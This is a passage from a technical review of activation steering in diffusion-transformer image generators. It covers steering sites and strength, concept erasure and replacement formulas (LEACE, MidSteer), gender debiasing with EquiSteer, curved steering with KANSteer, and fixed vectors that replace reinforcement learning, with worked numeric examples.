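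The remaining candidates are the image tokens and the text tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, chose the text tokens because there are far fewer (154 or 333 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 4,096 image tokens). Konovalova and colleagues also steer the text tokens, in all 19 of FLUX.1's double-stream blocks but none of its single-stream blocks.

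A vector added to the text stream affects the picture only when image tokens use information from the changed text tokens. It can't remove information already in the image tokens. Text tokens also have no position in the picture, so an edit that removes a person's glasses may also change the pose or the background. Konovalova and colleagues do not claim that their edits stay local.

### A block's update or its output

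Each block adds an update R to the state X that enters it, so its output is X + R. One can steer R alone or the whole output. Konovalova and colleagues argue for the output, using a single contrast pair.

Let X⁻ and R⁻ be the text state and update for the prompt without glasses, and X⁺ and R⁺ those for the prompt with glasses. To add glasses, the software should turn X⁻ + R⁻ into X⁺ + R⁺. Steering only the update gives

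X⁻ + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻) = X⁻ + R⁺

The update is now correct, but the incoming state still lacks glasses. The result misses the target by X⁺ − X⁻, the difference between the two incoming states. Steering the output instead gives

X⁻ + R⁻ + [(X⁺ + R⁺) − (X⁻ + R⁻)] = X⁺ + R⁺

which is exactly the target. For example, suppose that one number enters the block as 1 without glasses and 4 with glasses, and that the updates are 2 and 3. The outputs are then 3 and 7. Steering the update adds 1 and gives 4, which is 3 short of the target. Steering the output adds 4 and gives 7.

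The proof covers one pair and one block. With many pairs, the software adds an average difference, which fits no single prompt exactly. When all 19 blocks are steered, adding the full difference at each one can overshoot, because if the first block's output is already on target, the second block will compute roughly the right output on its own. Konovalova and colleagues also scale each token's vector to unit length, multiply it by a steering strength, and then restore the token's original length, so they don't add the raw difference. The proof is therefore a good reason to try adding the vector to the output first, but only an experiment can show whether that works better.

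Their experiment compared steering the block's output with steering the output of joint attention, which omits the feed-forward network's part of the update. On FLUX.1-schnell, steering at either site removed Snoopy about equally well, with CLIP scores of 18.7 for the block's output and 18.6 for attention. Steering the block's output did less damage to five other subjects, including Mickey and an ordinary dog. The average FID between steered and unsteered pictures of those subjects was 43, compared with 59 for attention.

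Without steering, there were 612 nudity detections. The most effective setting at each site reduced that to 85 when steering the block's output and 97 when steering attention. FID on ordinary pictures was also better with the block's output, at 32.3 compared with 34.5. The size of the FID gap is uncertain because the paper gives two scores, 33.9 and 68.7, for what appears to be the same attention setting. The block's output still looks like the better choice, mainly because of the Snoopy results.

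### Which blocks to steer

Li, Wang and colleagues added random noise to one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a time. Noise in early blocks made the picture unrecognisable, noise in middle blocks damaged the main subject or style, and noise in late blocks changed only small details. They therefore took their vector from block 10 of 24, where the concept should be clearest, and added it in blocks 3 to 10.

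Adding the vector only where the concept is clearest doesn't work well. In tests on art styles, a score of 1 meant the style was unchanged, and lower scores meant it had changed more. Steering several middle blocks lowered the score to 0.35. Steering several early blocks lowered it to 0.12 but distorted the images, and a predicted rating of their visual appeal fell from 6.6 to 5.0. Steering both groups gave a score of 0.14 and a rating of 6.4. Using a separate vector for each block did no better, so the direction must be similar in neighbouring blocks.

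Konovalova and colleagues also got better results from steering the early blocks. Steering roughly the first third of the double-stream blocks lowered Snoopy's score from 28.0 to 21.7. Steering the middle third lowered it to 24.9, and steering the last third lowered it to 26.2, barely below the 26.5 from steering the pooled vector alone. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also prefer the double-stream blocks to the text encoder and the single-stream blocks, because safety features learned in the double-stream blocks transfer better to new kinds of unsafe content.

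### One vector for every step

Konovalova and colleagues' finding that first-step vectors work as well as fresh ones comes from FLUX.1-schnell, which runs for four steps. They also tried steering only half of the steps:

| Steps steered | Vector | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0 |
| All four | Separate vector for each step | 18.7 |
| All four | Vector from the first step | 18.7 |
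| First two | Vector from the first step | 18.8 |
| Last two | Vector from the first step | 26.5 |

The last two steps contribute almost nothing. Their score of 26.5 is the same as for steering the pooled vector alone.

Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, but their own measurements show that the direction changes. Its cosine with the first-step direction is highest at the second step, where it still falls to 0.26 for the worst combination of concept and block, and lowest at the third or fourth. The first-step vector seems to work anyway because the text stream has lost most of its influence by the time the direction has drifted far. Konovalova and colleagues cite *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traced how features inside the same model affect one another. The text stream's share of that influence fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent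 at the fourth.

This fits other evidence that the layout forms early. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), researchers could read the layout of a hotel room from a diffusion model's activations by the fifth step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found a coarse composition at the first step of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attempts to change the composition in the final stage failed.

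Newer models behave similarly. *CAST* (2026) tracked how well a model's running prediction of the finished picture matched the prompt. The match rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11 percent of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent in FLUX.2-dev. With evenly spaced steps, the steep rise would take the first 6 to 11 steps out of 50, or fall within the first step of a four-step model.

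Li, Wang and colleagues also use one vector for all steps, but they take it from the middle of the process. They report that vectors from early or late steps also removed the concept, but altered the picture's structure or details more. Their numbers support this only weakly. For art styles, the middle vector changed the style slightly more than the others (it scored 0.14, against 0.16 for early steps and 0.20 for late ones, where lower means more change), but its pictures were rated lowest for visual appeal.

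The proposed explanation for why one vector is enough is that these models learn a straight path from noise to picture, so a direction measured at any point should hold along the whole path. But it is the latent that follows this straight path, and the activations inside the network needn't do the same. If the explanation were complete, the step at which the vector was measured also shouldn't matter.

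### When one vector should fail

A single vector should work if the concept's direction stays similar for as long as the steered site influences the picture, and fail if the direction changes while that influence is still strong. If the cosine between the vector and the correct direction for a step is 0.26, a vector of strength 10 moves the activations only 2.6 units along that direction and 9.7 units at right angles to it (2.6² + 9.7² ≈ 10²). The vector would then affect the concept weakly and might affect something else strongly.

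Fine details that form late, such as film grain or the texture of a fabric, are the most likely to cause problems. At the first step, the latent is pure noise, and the direction may mostly represent the layout that tends to go with the texture. The risk should be greater in models with many steps, and in U-Nets, where cross-attention resupplies the original text embedding at every step. Konovalova and colleagues used a cartoon character in a four-step model for their direct comparison, which is close to the easiest case.

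Some evidence suggests that a single vector also works in harder cases. On FLUX.1-dev, run for 28 steps, a first-step vector reduced the share of pictures in which GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style from 68 percent to 10 percent. But an art style affects composition and colour as well as brushwork, so this result doesn't establish whether a single vector works for details that form in late steps.

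Starting to add the vector late in generation should fail too, however good the vector is. Once the model has placed a pair of glasses on a face, a vector in the text stream can do little to remove them.

### Vectors from a distilled model

Konovalova and colleagues also took vectors from FLUX.1-schnell and used them on FLUX.1-dev. For Snoopy, the transferred vectors lowered the CLIP score from 27.4 to 17.0, and FLUX.1-dev's own vectors lowered it to 16.4. Of 605 nudity detections, 156 remained with the transferred vectors and 152 with the model's own. Results for artists' styles were less consistent. GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh in 20 percent of pictures with the transferred vector, twice as many as with the model's own, but for the illustrator Kelly McKernan the rates were equal.

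The two models' nudity vectors are similar but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 across the blocks, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. The models share a design and text encoders, so transfer between them doesn't imply that a vector would work in an unrelated generator.

Gaintseva and colleagues had already done something similar with cross-attention. They computed vectors in a single step on the distilled models SDXL-Turbo and SANA-Sprint and used them at every step of the full SDXL and SANA. Each layer then needs one vector instead of a set. Sharing vectors between FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev saves very little computation, because the one step that the method needs takes 0.55 seconds per prompt on schnell and 0.57 seconds on dev. But it lets a provider offering both models maintain one set of vectors instead of two.

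## Adding, removing and replacing a concept

A concept vector can add glasses to a face or remove them. A vector that points from one concept to another can also replace the first with the second. Each operation is one line of arithmetic on an activation h, using the concept's unit vector v. For h = (2, 4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 4.4, so h contains 4.4 units of the concept.

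| Operation | Formula | Result | Units of the concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with α = 2 | h + αv | (3.2, 5.6, 3) | 6.4 |
| Removal | h − (h · v)v | (−0.64, 0.48, 3) | 0 |
| Reflection | h − 2(h · v)v | (−3.28, −3.04, 3) | −4.4 |

Addition with a negative steering strength α subtracts the concept. Removal, also known as projection, subtracts as much of the concept as h contains. Reflection subtracts twice as much, which turns 4.4 units into −4.4. The third number in h stays at 3 throughout because the third number in v is zero.

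In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues combine removal and reflection in one formula, h − β(h · v)v. A β of 1 gives removal, a β of 2 gives reflection, and values between 0 and 1 only weaken the concept.

Removal leaves a face with zero units along v, which is below the usual level for a bare face. In the earlier worked example, which used the same vector, faces without glasses averaged 1.5 units and faces with glasses averaged 6.5. Reflection takes a face much further below the bare-face level. Only a test can show whether the network still draws an ordinary face from such an activation.

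### Setting the strength

The simplest option is to use the same steering strength for every prompt, but prompts differ in how strongly they express a concept. "A furious man" expresses more anger than "an angry man", so a strength that suits one will be too weak or too strong for the other.

A fixed strength also changes pictures that never contained the concept. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) demonstrates this by trying to blur only pictures of a chosen subject, such as bananas. With a fixed strength, pictures with and without the subject changed equally. When the strength depended on the activations, banana pictures became blurrier and others changed little. But the blur usually spread across the picture instead of staying on the banana.

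In *CASteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues set the strength separately for each image patch, using the patch's own dot product:

α = max(β(h · v), 0)

The software then subtracts αv. Suppose that a patch showing glasses has a dot product of 4.4 and a patch of wall has −0.5. With β = 2, the software subtracts 8.8v from the first patch and nothing from the wall. Without the clipping at zero, reflection would turn the wall's −0.5 into +0.5, adding a trace of glasses where there were none.

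Clipping helped in some tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95 percent of pictures made without steering, 35 percent made with unclipped steering and 25 percent made with clipped steering. For Kelly McKernan's style, the rate was 5 percent with or without clipping.

Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2 even when they only want to erase a concept. Their better argument for this is that lower values suppressed the concept less in their tests. They also argue that reflection preserves the activation's length and so leaves unrelated information intact, but plain removal doesn't alter the unrelated part either, as the unchanged 3 in the table shows.

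Without clipping, the whole operation is multiplication by a fixed matrix. If every step uses the same vector, engineers can multiply this matrix into the layer's weights, so generation takes no extra time. Strictly speaking, this changes the weights rather than steering the model, but the pictures are the same. This doesn't work with clipping, because the software has to check the sign of the dot product for each patch.

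FLUX.1's text tokens have no position in the picture, so Konovalova and colleagues can't set the strength patch by patch. They use a gate, a multiplier that reduces the strength when the concept seems irrelevant:

α = γ · η · c

Here γ is the base strength. The factor c is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and of the concept's name. The software calculates it once per prompt, sets negative values to zero and caps it at 0.15 for FLUX.1. The factor η comes from a linear classifier, trained on the same contrast pairs, that estimates the probability p that a block's text activations contain the concept:

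η = p / (1 − p), up to a maximum of 20

A probability of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.25, 0.5 gives 1, and 0.9 gives 9. The strength is zero if the prompt is unrelated to the concept, and close to zero if the classifier detects no sign of the concept in the activations.

For a named character, the similarity factor works almost like a switch. It reached its maximum on every Snoopy prompt. On prompts for five other subjects, it was zero 47 percent of the time and at its maximum only 1.5 percent of the time. An artist's style correlates weakly with many unrelated prompts, so for styles the software treats any similarity below 0.2 as zero.

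The gate doesn't guarantee that other subjects stay the same. With the gate, at γ = 225, Snoopy's CLIP score fell to 15.0 and the average FID of the other five subjects was 64. Without it, at γ = 25, Snoopy's score was 16.7 and the average FID was 50. The comparison isn't quite fair because the gated version removed more of Snoopy, but it offers no evidence that the gate protected the other subjects. Konovalova and colleagues consider the gate optional for a single concept but essential when several vectors are active at once, since each vector should apply only to its own prompts.

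*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) instead multiplies the vector by the length of the current activation, so that the same setting produces a similar relative change everywhere. It then amplifies the difference between the steered and unsteered estimates of the finished picture, much as classifier-free guidance does with its two predictions.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses control theory to show that common steering methods work like a heater whose output is proportional to how far the room is below its target temperature. Such a heater leaves the room slightly too cold, because at the target it would produce no heat to replace what the room loses. To correct this, the paper adds one term that accumulates past errors across layers and another that responds to how fast the error is changing. In the language model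 Qwen2.5-3B, proportional steering left part of the original error, while using all three terms brought it close to zero.

### What a stronger setting costs

Konovalova and colleagues measured the side effects of stronger steering by removing glasses, hats and smiles from pictures made with FLUX.1-schnell. For each concept, two people judged whether it was present in 120 images, without knowing which ones were steered. FID again compares the steered images with the unsteered ones.

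| Base strength γ | Glasses present | FID | Hat present | FID | Smile present | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.2% | – | 90.0% | – | 71.8% | – |
| 10 | 86.3% | 57 | 82.6% | 50 | 69.6% | 59 |
| 20 | 78.9% | 77 | 71.5% | 69 | 65.9% | 77 |
| 30 | 52.2% | 104 | 47.8% | 87 | 47.4% | 94 |

Even at the strongest setting, about half of the images still had glasses. With 120 images, the sampling error on that figure is about 9 percentage points either way, so the drop from 93.2 percent is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

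Some of the rise in FID is intended, because a picture without glasses has to differ from one with them. But at γ = 10, FID had already reached 57 while the share of images with glasses had fallen by only 7 points, so most of the change must have affected something else, such as the pose or the background. The CLIP score did not reflect this and rose slightly, from 30.7 to 31.3 at the strongest setting.

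Removing Snoopy involves the same trade-off. Without the gate, raising γ from 10 to 25 lowered his CLIP score from 23.4 to 16.7, but it also raised the average FID of the other five subjects from 33 to 50. Mickey Mouse's CLIP score hardly changed, so he was still there, but in a different picture. In a real service, stronger steering would therefore also alter images for people who never asked for the forbidden concept.

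Very high strengths also damage the prompt. Because Konovalova and colleagues restore each token's original length, a larger α turns the token towards −v, and at the extreme nothing of the original word would remain. Moving in a straight line may also be wrong at high strength, which is why *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replaces the fixed direction with a learned path.

### Removing a concept with the least disturbance

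Some damage is avoidable. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula for removing a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It considers every affine map, meaning every way of multiplying h by a matrix A and adding a constant vector b, and solves this problem:

minimise E‖Ah + b − h‖² subject to Cov(Ah + b, C) = 0

As before, C is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. Zero covariance means that the activations no longer correlate linearly with the concept, or equivalently, that their average is the same with and without it. No linear classifier can then predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess, at least under the usual (convex) measures of error.

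For one concept, and activations whose covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the solution is

h′ = h − [u · (h − μ)] s, where u = Σ⁻¹s / (s · Σ⁻¹s)

Here s is the mean difference and μ is the average activation. The matrix Σ records how much each number in h varies and which numbers vary together. Like plain removal, LEACE moves the activation along s, but it measures how far to move using another direction, u, which corrects for other features that happen to overlap with s.

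Suppose an activation has two numbers, and glasses are equally common in indoor and outdoor images. The first number is 1 for indoor images and −1 for outdoor ones. The second is the first number plus 1 if the image contains glasses, and the first number minus 1 if it doesn't.

| Picture | Original | Plain removal | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, glasses | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Indoors, no glasses | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
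| Outdoors, glasses | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Outdoors, no glasses | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The mean difference is (0, 2), so plain removal sets the second number to zero, which also deletes the information that number contained about the setting. LEACE keeps the part of the second number that can be predicted from the first. Both methods make it impossible to tell who had glasses, but the average squared change is 2 with plain removal and 1 with LEACE.

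In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain removal is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and Σ is the identity matrix (every variance is 1 and every correlation is zero). Then μ disappears from the formula and u becomes s / (s · s), so the amount to subtract is (h · s)s / (s · s), which equals (h · v)v.

When activations don't meet these conditions, plain removal still eliminates the linear correlation, but it changes the activations more than necessary. Correlated features cause the problem shown in the table, and a nonzero average causes another. If half of the faces in the earlier example have glasses, the overall average along v is 4 units. Plain removal sets every face to 0, which shifts the average by 4 units, while LEACE sets every face to 4, which keeps the average where it was.

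LEACE isn't ideal for a safeguard either, because it makes glasses undetectable rather than absent. It moves faces without glasses up from 1.5 to 4, towards the faces that have them. The problem shrinks when the concept is rare in the sample. If only 1 percent of the faces have glasses, the average is 1.55, and LEACE moves nearly every face to where faces without glasses normally are. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix from 50,000 general prompts unrelated to the concepts they steer, so any single concept should be rare.

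The best evidence on how much damage can be avoided comes from language models. *LEACE* reports erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The unmodified model needed 0.69 bits per byte to predict text (higher is worse). The LEACE method raised this to 1.73, while a projection that ignored the average and the correlations raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions made no difference. The gap between the two methods may be smaller in image generators, or for a narrower concept than parts of speech.

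LEACE's guarantee also has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank pictures by whether they contain a concept, even when its average is the same with and without the concept. Suppose a score is 0 for every picture with glasses, −3 for a quarter of the pictures without, and 1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, yet a picture without glasses gets the higher score three times out of four. The layers after the edit also aren't linear, so they might still recover the concept from patterns that a linear classifier can't use. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing all such recovery without destroying other information is generally intractable.

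### Turning horses into motorcycles

Removing a concept doesn't specify what should replace it. Reflection can replace a concept with a chosen one if v points from the first to the second. Suppose that (5, 0) stands for a horse and (0, 5) for a motorcycle. The unit vector from horse to motorcycle is about (−0.71, 0.71), and reflecting (5, 0) along it gives (0, 5). The same reflection also turns (0, 5) into (5, 0), so a request for a motorcycle produces a horse.

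Gaintseva and colleagues designed MidSteer to work in one direction only. It looks for the smallest affine change that meets this condition:

Cov(f(h), horse) = Cov(h, motorcycle)

After the change, the activations are related to the label "horse" as they used to be to the label "motorcycle". If the activations average zero and have the identity matrix as their covariance, the solution is

f(h) = h + [(h · a) / (a · a)] (b − a)

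where a is the covariance of h with "horse" and b is its covariance with "motorcycle". The software measures how much horse the activation contains, takes that amount out and puts in the same amount of motorcycle. In the example, the motorcycle (0, 5) contains no horse, so it stays as it is. If b is zero, nothing replaces the horse and the formula reduces to removal.

The experiments used SDXL, with 80 prompt templates per subject and ten images for each. They also included LEACE-Switch, a version of reflection that corrects for the average and the correlations but still works in both directions.

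| Method | Motorcycle score on horse prompts | Motorcycle score on motorcycle prompts | Change to motorcycle pictures (FID) | Change to cow pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Plain reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Plain reflection and LEACE-Switch also changed the pictures for prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. With plain reflection, the horse score on those prompts rose from 51.8 to 68.3, so the pictures had mostly become horses. MidSteer left the motorcycle score on those prompts unchanged.

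On the cow pictures, LEACE-Switch did nearly as well as MidSteer, so most of the improvement over plain reflection comes from correcting for the average and the correlations. The pattern was the same for pictures of pigs and dogs, but plain reflection changed pictures of a legislator slightly less than MidSteer did, with an FID of 24.6 compared with 27.2.

The difference between one-way and two-way replacement could matter a great deal in a safeguard. A filter that used reflection to replace violence with peaceful scenes might also add violence to pictures when people asked for peaceful ones.

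MidSteer needs more preparation than a mean difference. For SANA, estimating the covariance matrix from 50,000 samples took just under 15 minutes, but engineers need to do this only once per model. Each new pair of concepts then takes about a minute on one high-end graphics card. Because the map is affine, engineers can build it into the weights, as they can with unclipped removal.

### Balancing the people in a picture

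Image generators often draw the same kind of person for a given profession. When prompted for a photo of a nurse, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a man in only 0.7 percent of images. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with concept removal and addition to even out such results without retraining the model.

At the first denoising step, the software checks whether the prompt already names an attribute, as "a photo of a male nurse" does. It takes the highest dot product between the attribute's vector and any image patch in one chosen layer. The threshold is halfway between the average for prompts that name the attribute and the average for prompts that don't. If the highest dot product exceeds the threshold for any attribute, the software doesn't modify the generation at any step.

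Otherwise, it picks an attribute at random with equal probability. At every layer and step, it removes the components along all the attribute vectors and then adds the chosen one:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + αv

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the attribute directions. They are needed because the vectors for "male" and "female" may overlap, in which case removing one after the other would leave a remainder. The strength α is the highest dot product, averaged over prompts that name the attribute, so the software adds about as much of the attribute as an explicit request would.

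The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of eight professions and used CLIP to classify the people as male or female. They then measured the gap between one gender's share and 0.5, averaged over the professions. A gap of 0.5 would mean that the images for each profession showed only one gender.

| Model | Gap without steering | Gap with EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.051 |
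| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.075 |
| SANA | 0.473 | 0.097 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of men among nurses rose to 43 percent and the share of women among technicians rose from 0.7 to 37.5 percent. Scores for image quality and for how well ordinary pictures matched their captions hardly changed.

Gaintseva and colleagues also tested what each component contributes. Addition alone reduced the gap to 0.165, and removing the existing attributes before the addition reduced it to 0.095. But without the gate, the software sometimes overrode explicit requests. When the prompt specified a man, only 73 percent of the pictures showed one. The gate raised this to 99.5 percent and reduced the gap for neutral prompts to 0.051.

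The method can also balance other attributes, such as eyeglasses. Eyeglasses have only one vector, because these models handle negation poorly and may draw glasses even for "a man with no eyeglasses". When the random choice is "without", the software only removes the glasses vector, without adding another. This reduced the gap for glasses from 0.270 to 0.085 on SDXL but only from 0.234 to 0.175 on SANA.

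EquiSteer sometimes works less well when a scene has several people. On SANA, compositional prompts, including those with several people, had a gap of 0.295. Steering cut it by about half, compared with about four fifths for standard prompts. This is probably because the gate makes one decision for the whole image, so it can't leave a man specified in the prompt unchanged while steering a person beside him whose gender wasn't specified. The equal split is a design choice, and the same arithmetic would work with any other target, such as the actual share of men among nurses.

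## When one straight direction is not enough

All the arithmetic so far relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each concept has one direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized this hypothesis for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connecting measuring a concept along a direction with changing it by adding a vector.

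*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

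Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and test data. GloVe's word vectors, for example, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified black and white pieces with 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent.

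### Detecting a concept and moving through it

The hypothesis is often taken to cover two different claims. One is that a straight direction can detect a concept, so that a dot product tells curly hair from straight hair. The other is that moving along this direction passes through the natural states in between, so that half the steering strength gives wavy hair. The first can be true without the second. Suppose that the activations for three kinds of hair are as follows:

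| Hair | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Wavy | (2, 3) | 2 |
| Curly | (4, 0) | 4 |

The dot products put straight, wavy and curly hair in the right order, so (1, 0) detects curliness perfectly. But steering straight hair halfway towards curly gives (2, 0), while wavy hair is at (2, 3). The model may never reach (2, 0) on its own, and we can't tell from the arithmetic what picture it would draw from there.

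In a well-known example from language models, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the circle's centre, far from Tuesday and Wednesday. When Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along such straight lines in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, its answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they followed a curve fitted through the days instead, the answers moved through the week in order.

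A direction that detects a concept may not control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the language model Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places and other entities. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Adding the mean difference between the groups was meant to make the model refuse, but it made the model invent more answers. Another direction that detected invented entities was about 83 degrees away from the one that produced refusals. A single direction both detected and controlled a simpler behaviour, the formatting of computer-readable output.

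Separation along the mean difference is still a useful sign of how easily a behaviour can be steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that behaviours were easier to steer when examples with and without them overlapped less along that direction.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B worked only in later layers. It had no effect in a middle layer, although a small nonlinear network could decode the concepts there.

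### From straight hair to coily hair

Butt and colleagues, in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the claim about intermediate states in an image generator. For each concept, they wrote five prompts that differed only in one phrase. For hair, the phrases were "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily". Each set of five pictures started from the same noise. They recorded what the last double-stream block of FLUX.1 added to the image patches, then drew a line from the average for the first phrase to the average for the last.

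They then measured how much of the change from the first stage to each middle stage pointed away from that line. A score of 0 means the stage lies on the line, and 1 means the change is at right angles to it. Wavy hair in the example above would score 3/√13, or about 0.83. Every middle stage of every concept scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

Butt and colleagues take a score of 0.7 to mean that at most 30 percent of the change lies along the line. If the score is a ratio of lengths, as the name "residual norm" suggests, this reading overstates the problem. By Pythagoras' theorem, the part along the line would be √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71 percent of the total length, though the stages would still be well off the line.

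Some of the deviation may come from the wording, since "slightly wavy" and "coily" can differ in more than degree. Some concepts are also unlikely to form a straight line. A chrysalis, for example, isn't halfway between a caterpillar and a butterfly in the way that medium hair is halfway between short and long. But hair length and beard length deviated too, so the choice of concepts can't be the whole explanation.

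### Steering along a curve

To follow the bend, Butt and colleagues developed KANSteer, which replaces the fixed vector with a curve:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

The function e turns the activation x into a number, its position along the concept. The function γ turns a position into a point on the curve. The software finds the current position, moves α further along, subtracts the old point on the curve from the new one, and adds the result to x.

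In the hair example, let positions 0, 1 and 2 stand for straight, wavy and curly. Moving one unit from straight hair adds (2, 3), and moving one unit from wavy hair adds (2, −3). So the vector that a given setting adds depends on the hair already in the picture. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the formula always adds αw, which is ordinary steering.

The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which here give each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation its own smooth function of the position. Butt and colleagues trained the curve on 800 sets of pictures to reproduce the differences between every pair of stages. They first dropped the 1 percent of patches with the largest activations because these patches would have dominated the training error. Deleting the block's contribution to them did not visibly change the pictures.

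The main measure, directional CLIP, measures how closely the change in the picture matches the change in the text, so higher is better. FID compares the steered pictures with pictures from direct prompts for each stage.

| Model | Directional CLIP, straight line | Directional CLIP, KANSteer | FID, straight line | FID, KANSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
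| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

All three rows use the curve fitted on one-step activations. With the straight line, hair stayed straight as the strength increased and then suddenly curled, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. KANSteer also still outperformed the straight line when the researchers fitted both methods to the first three stages and steered towards all five.

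The bend probably explains only part of KANSteer's improvement. A straight line can in principle reach the last stage exactly, so if the bend were the only reason, KANSteer's lead should be smallest there. But in the detailed results for ten concepts on one-step FLUX.1-schnell, its average lead in directional CLIP was about 0.09 at the last stage and 0.05 at the three middle ones. For coily hair, the scores were 0.283 with KANSteer and 0.139 with the straight line. A better straight vector might have narrowed the gap.

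The curve also failed to explain 47 percent of the variation in how activations changed between stages, compared with 62 percent for the line. Even for hair curliness, where the learned curve bent the most, a straight line captured about 75 percent of the variation along the curve.

### Fixed vectors in place of reinforcement learning

Meral and colleagues found that fixed vectors can do far more than these results suggest. They studied generators improved with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a program scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The score, or reward, might measure whether a shop sign shows the requested words. Those words change with every prompt, so one would expect the model to need a different adjustment for each.

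Meral and colleagues added fixed vectors to the outputs of the original model's blocks without changing its weights. A vector could depend on the block, whether it applied to text or image tokens, whether the step was early or late, and whether the pass used the prompt, but not on what the prompt asked for. Every token in a stream received the same vector. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this came to 188 vectors with about 289,000 numbers in total, compared with the 18.8 million that the reinforcement learning had trained.

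The table shows what share of the reward gain the vectors recovered. "Averaged" vectors are mean differences between the two models' activations, and "fitted" vectors come from optimisation.

| Base model | What the reward measures | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Composition (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
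| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, different training setup | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on the vectors alone, starting from zero. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this produced 104.6 percent of the original gain in text rendering and 103.6 percent of the gain in PickScore. In a study, 25 raters liked the steered pictures about as much as those from the models with retrained weights.

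Fixed vectors did less well at teaching a model something new. Meral and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev to draw six fictional people, then tried to reproduce the result with vectors. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81 to 91 percent for a weight change with the same number of parameters. The vectors often captured a person's general appearance but not their identity. This fits the researchers' view that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already do.

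### How the same shift changes each picture differently

A fixed vector contains no information about the words on a sign, so the rest of the network has to supply it. Joint attention is one place where this happens. Let m be the share of its attention that an image patch gives to text tokens, with the rest going to image tokens. If steering shifts every text key by the same vector δ, the share changes to m′:

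m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d)

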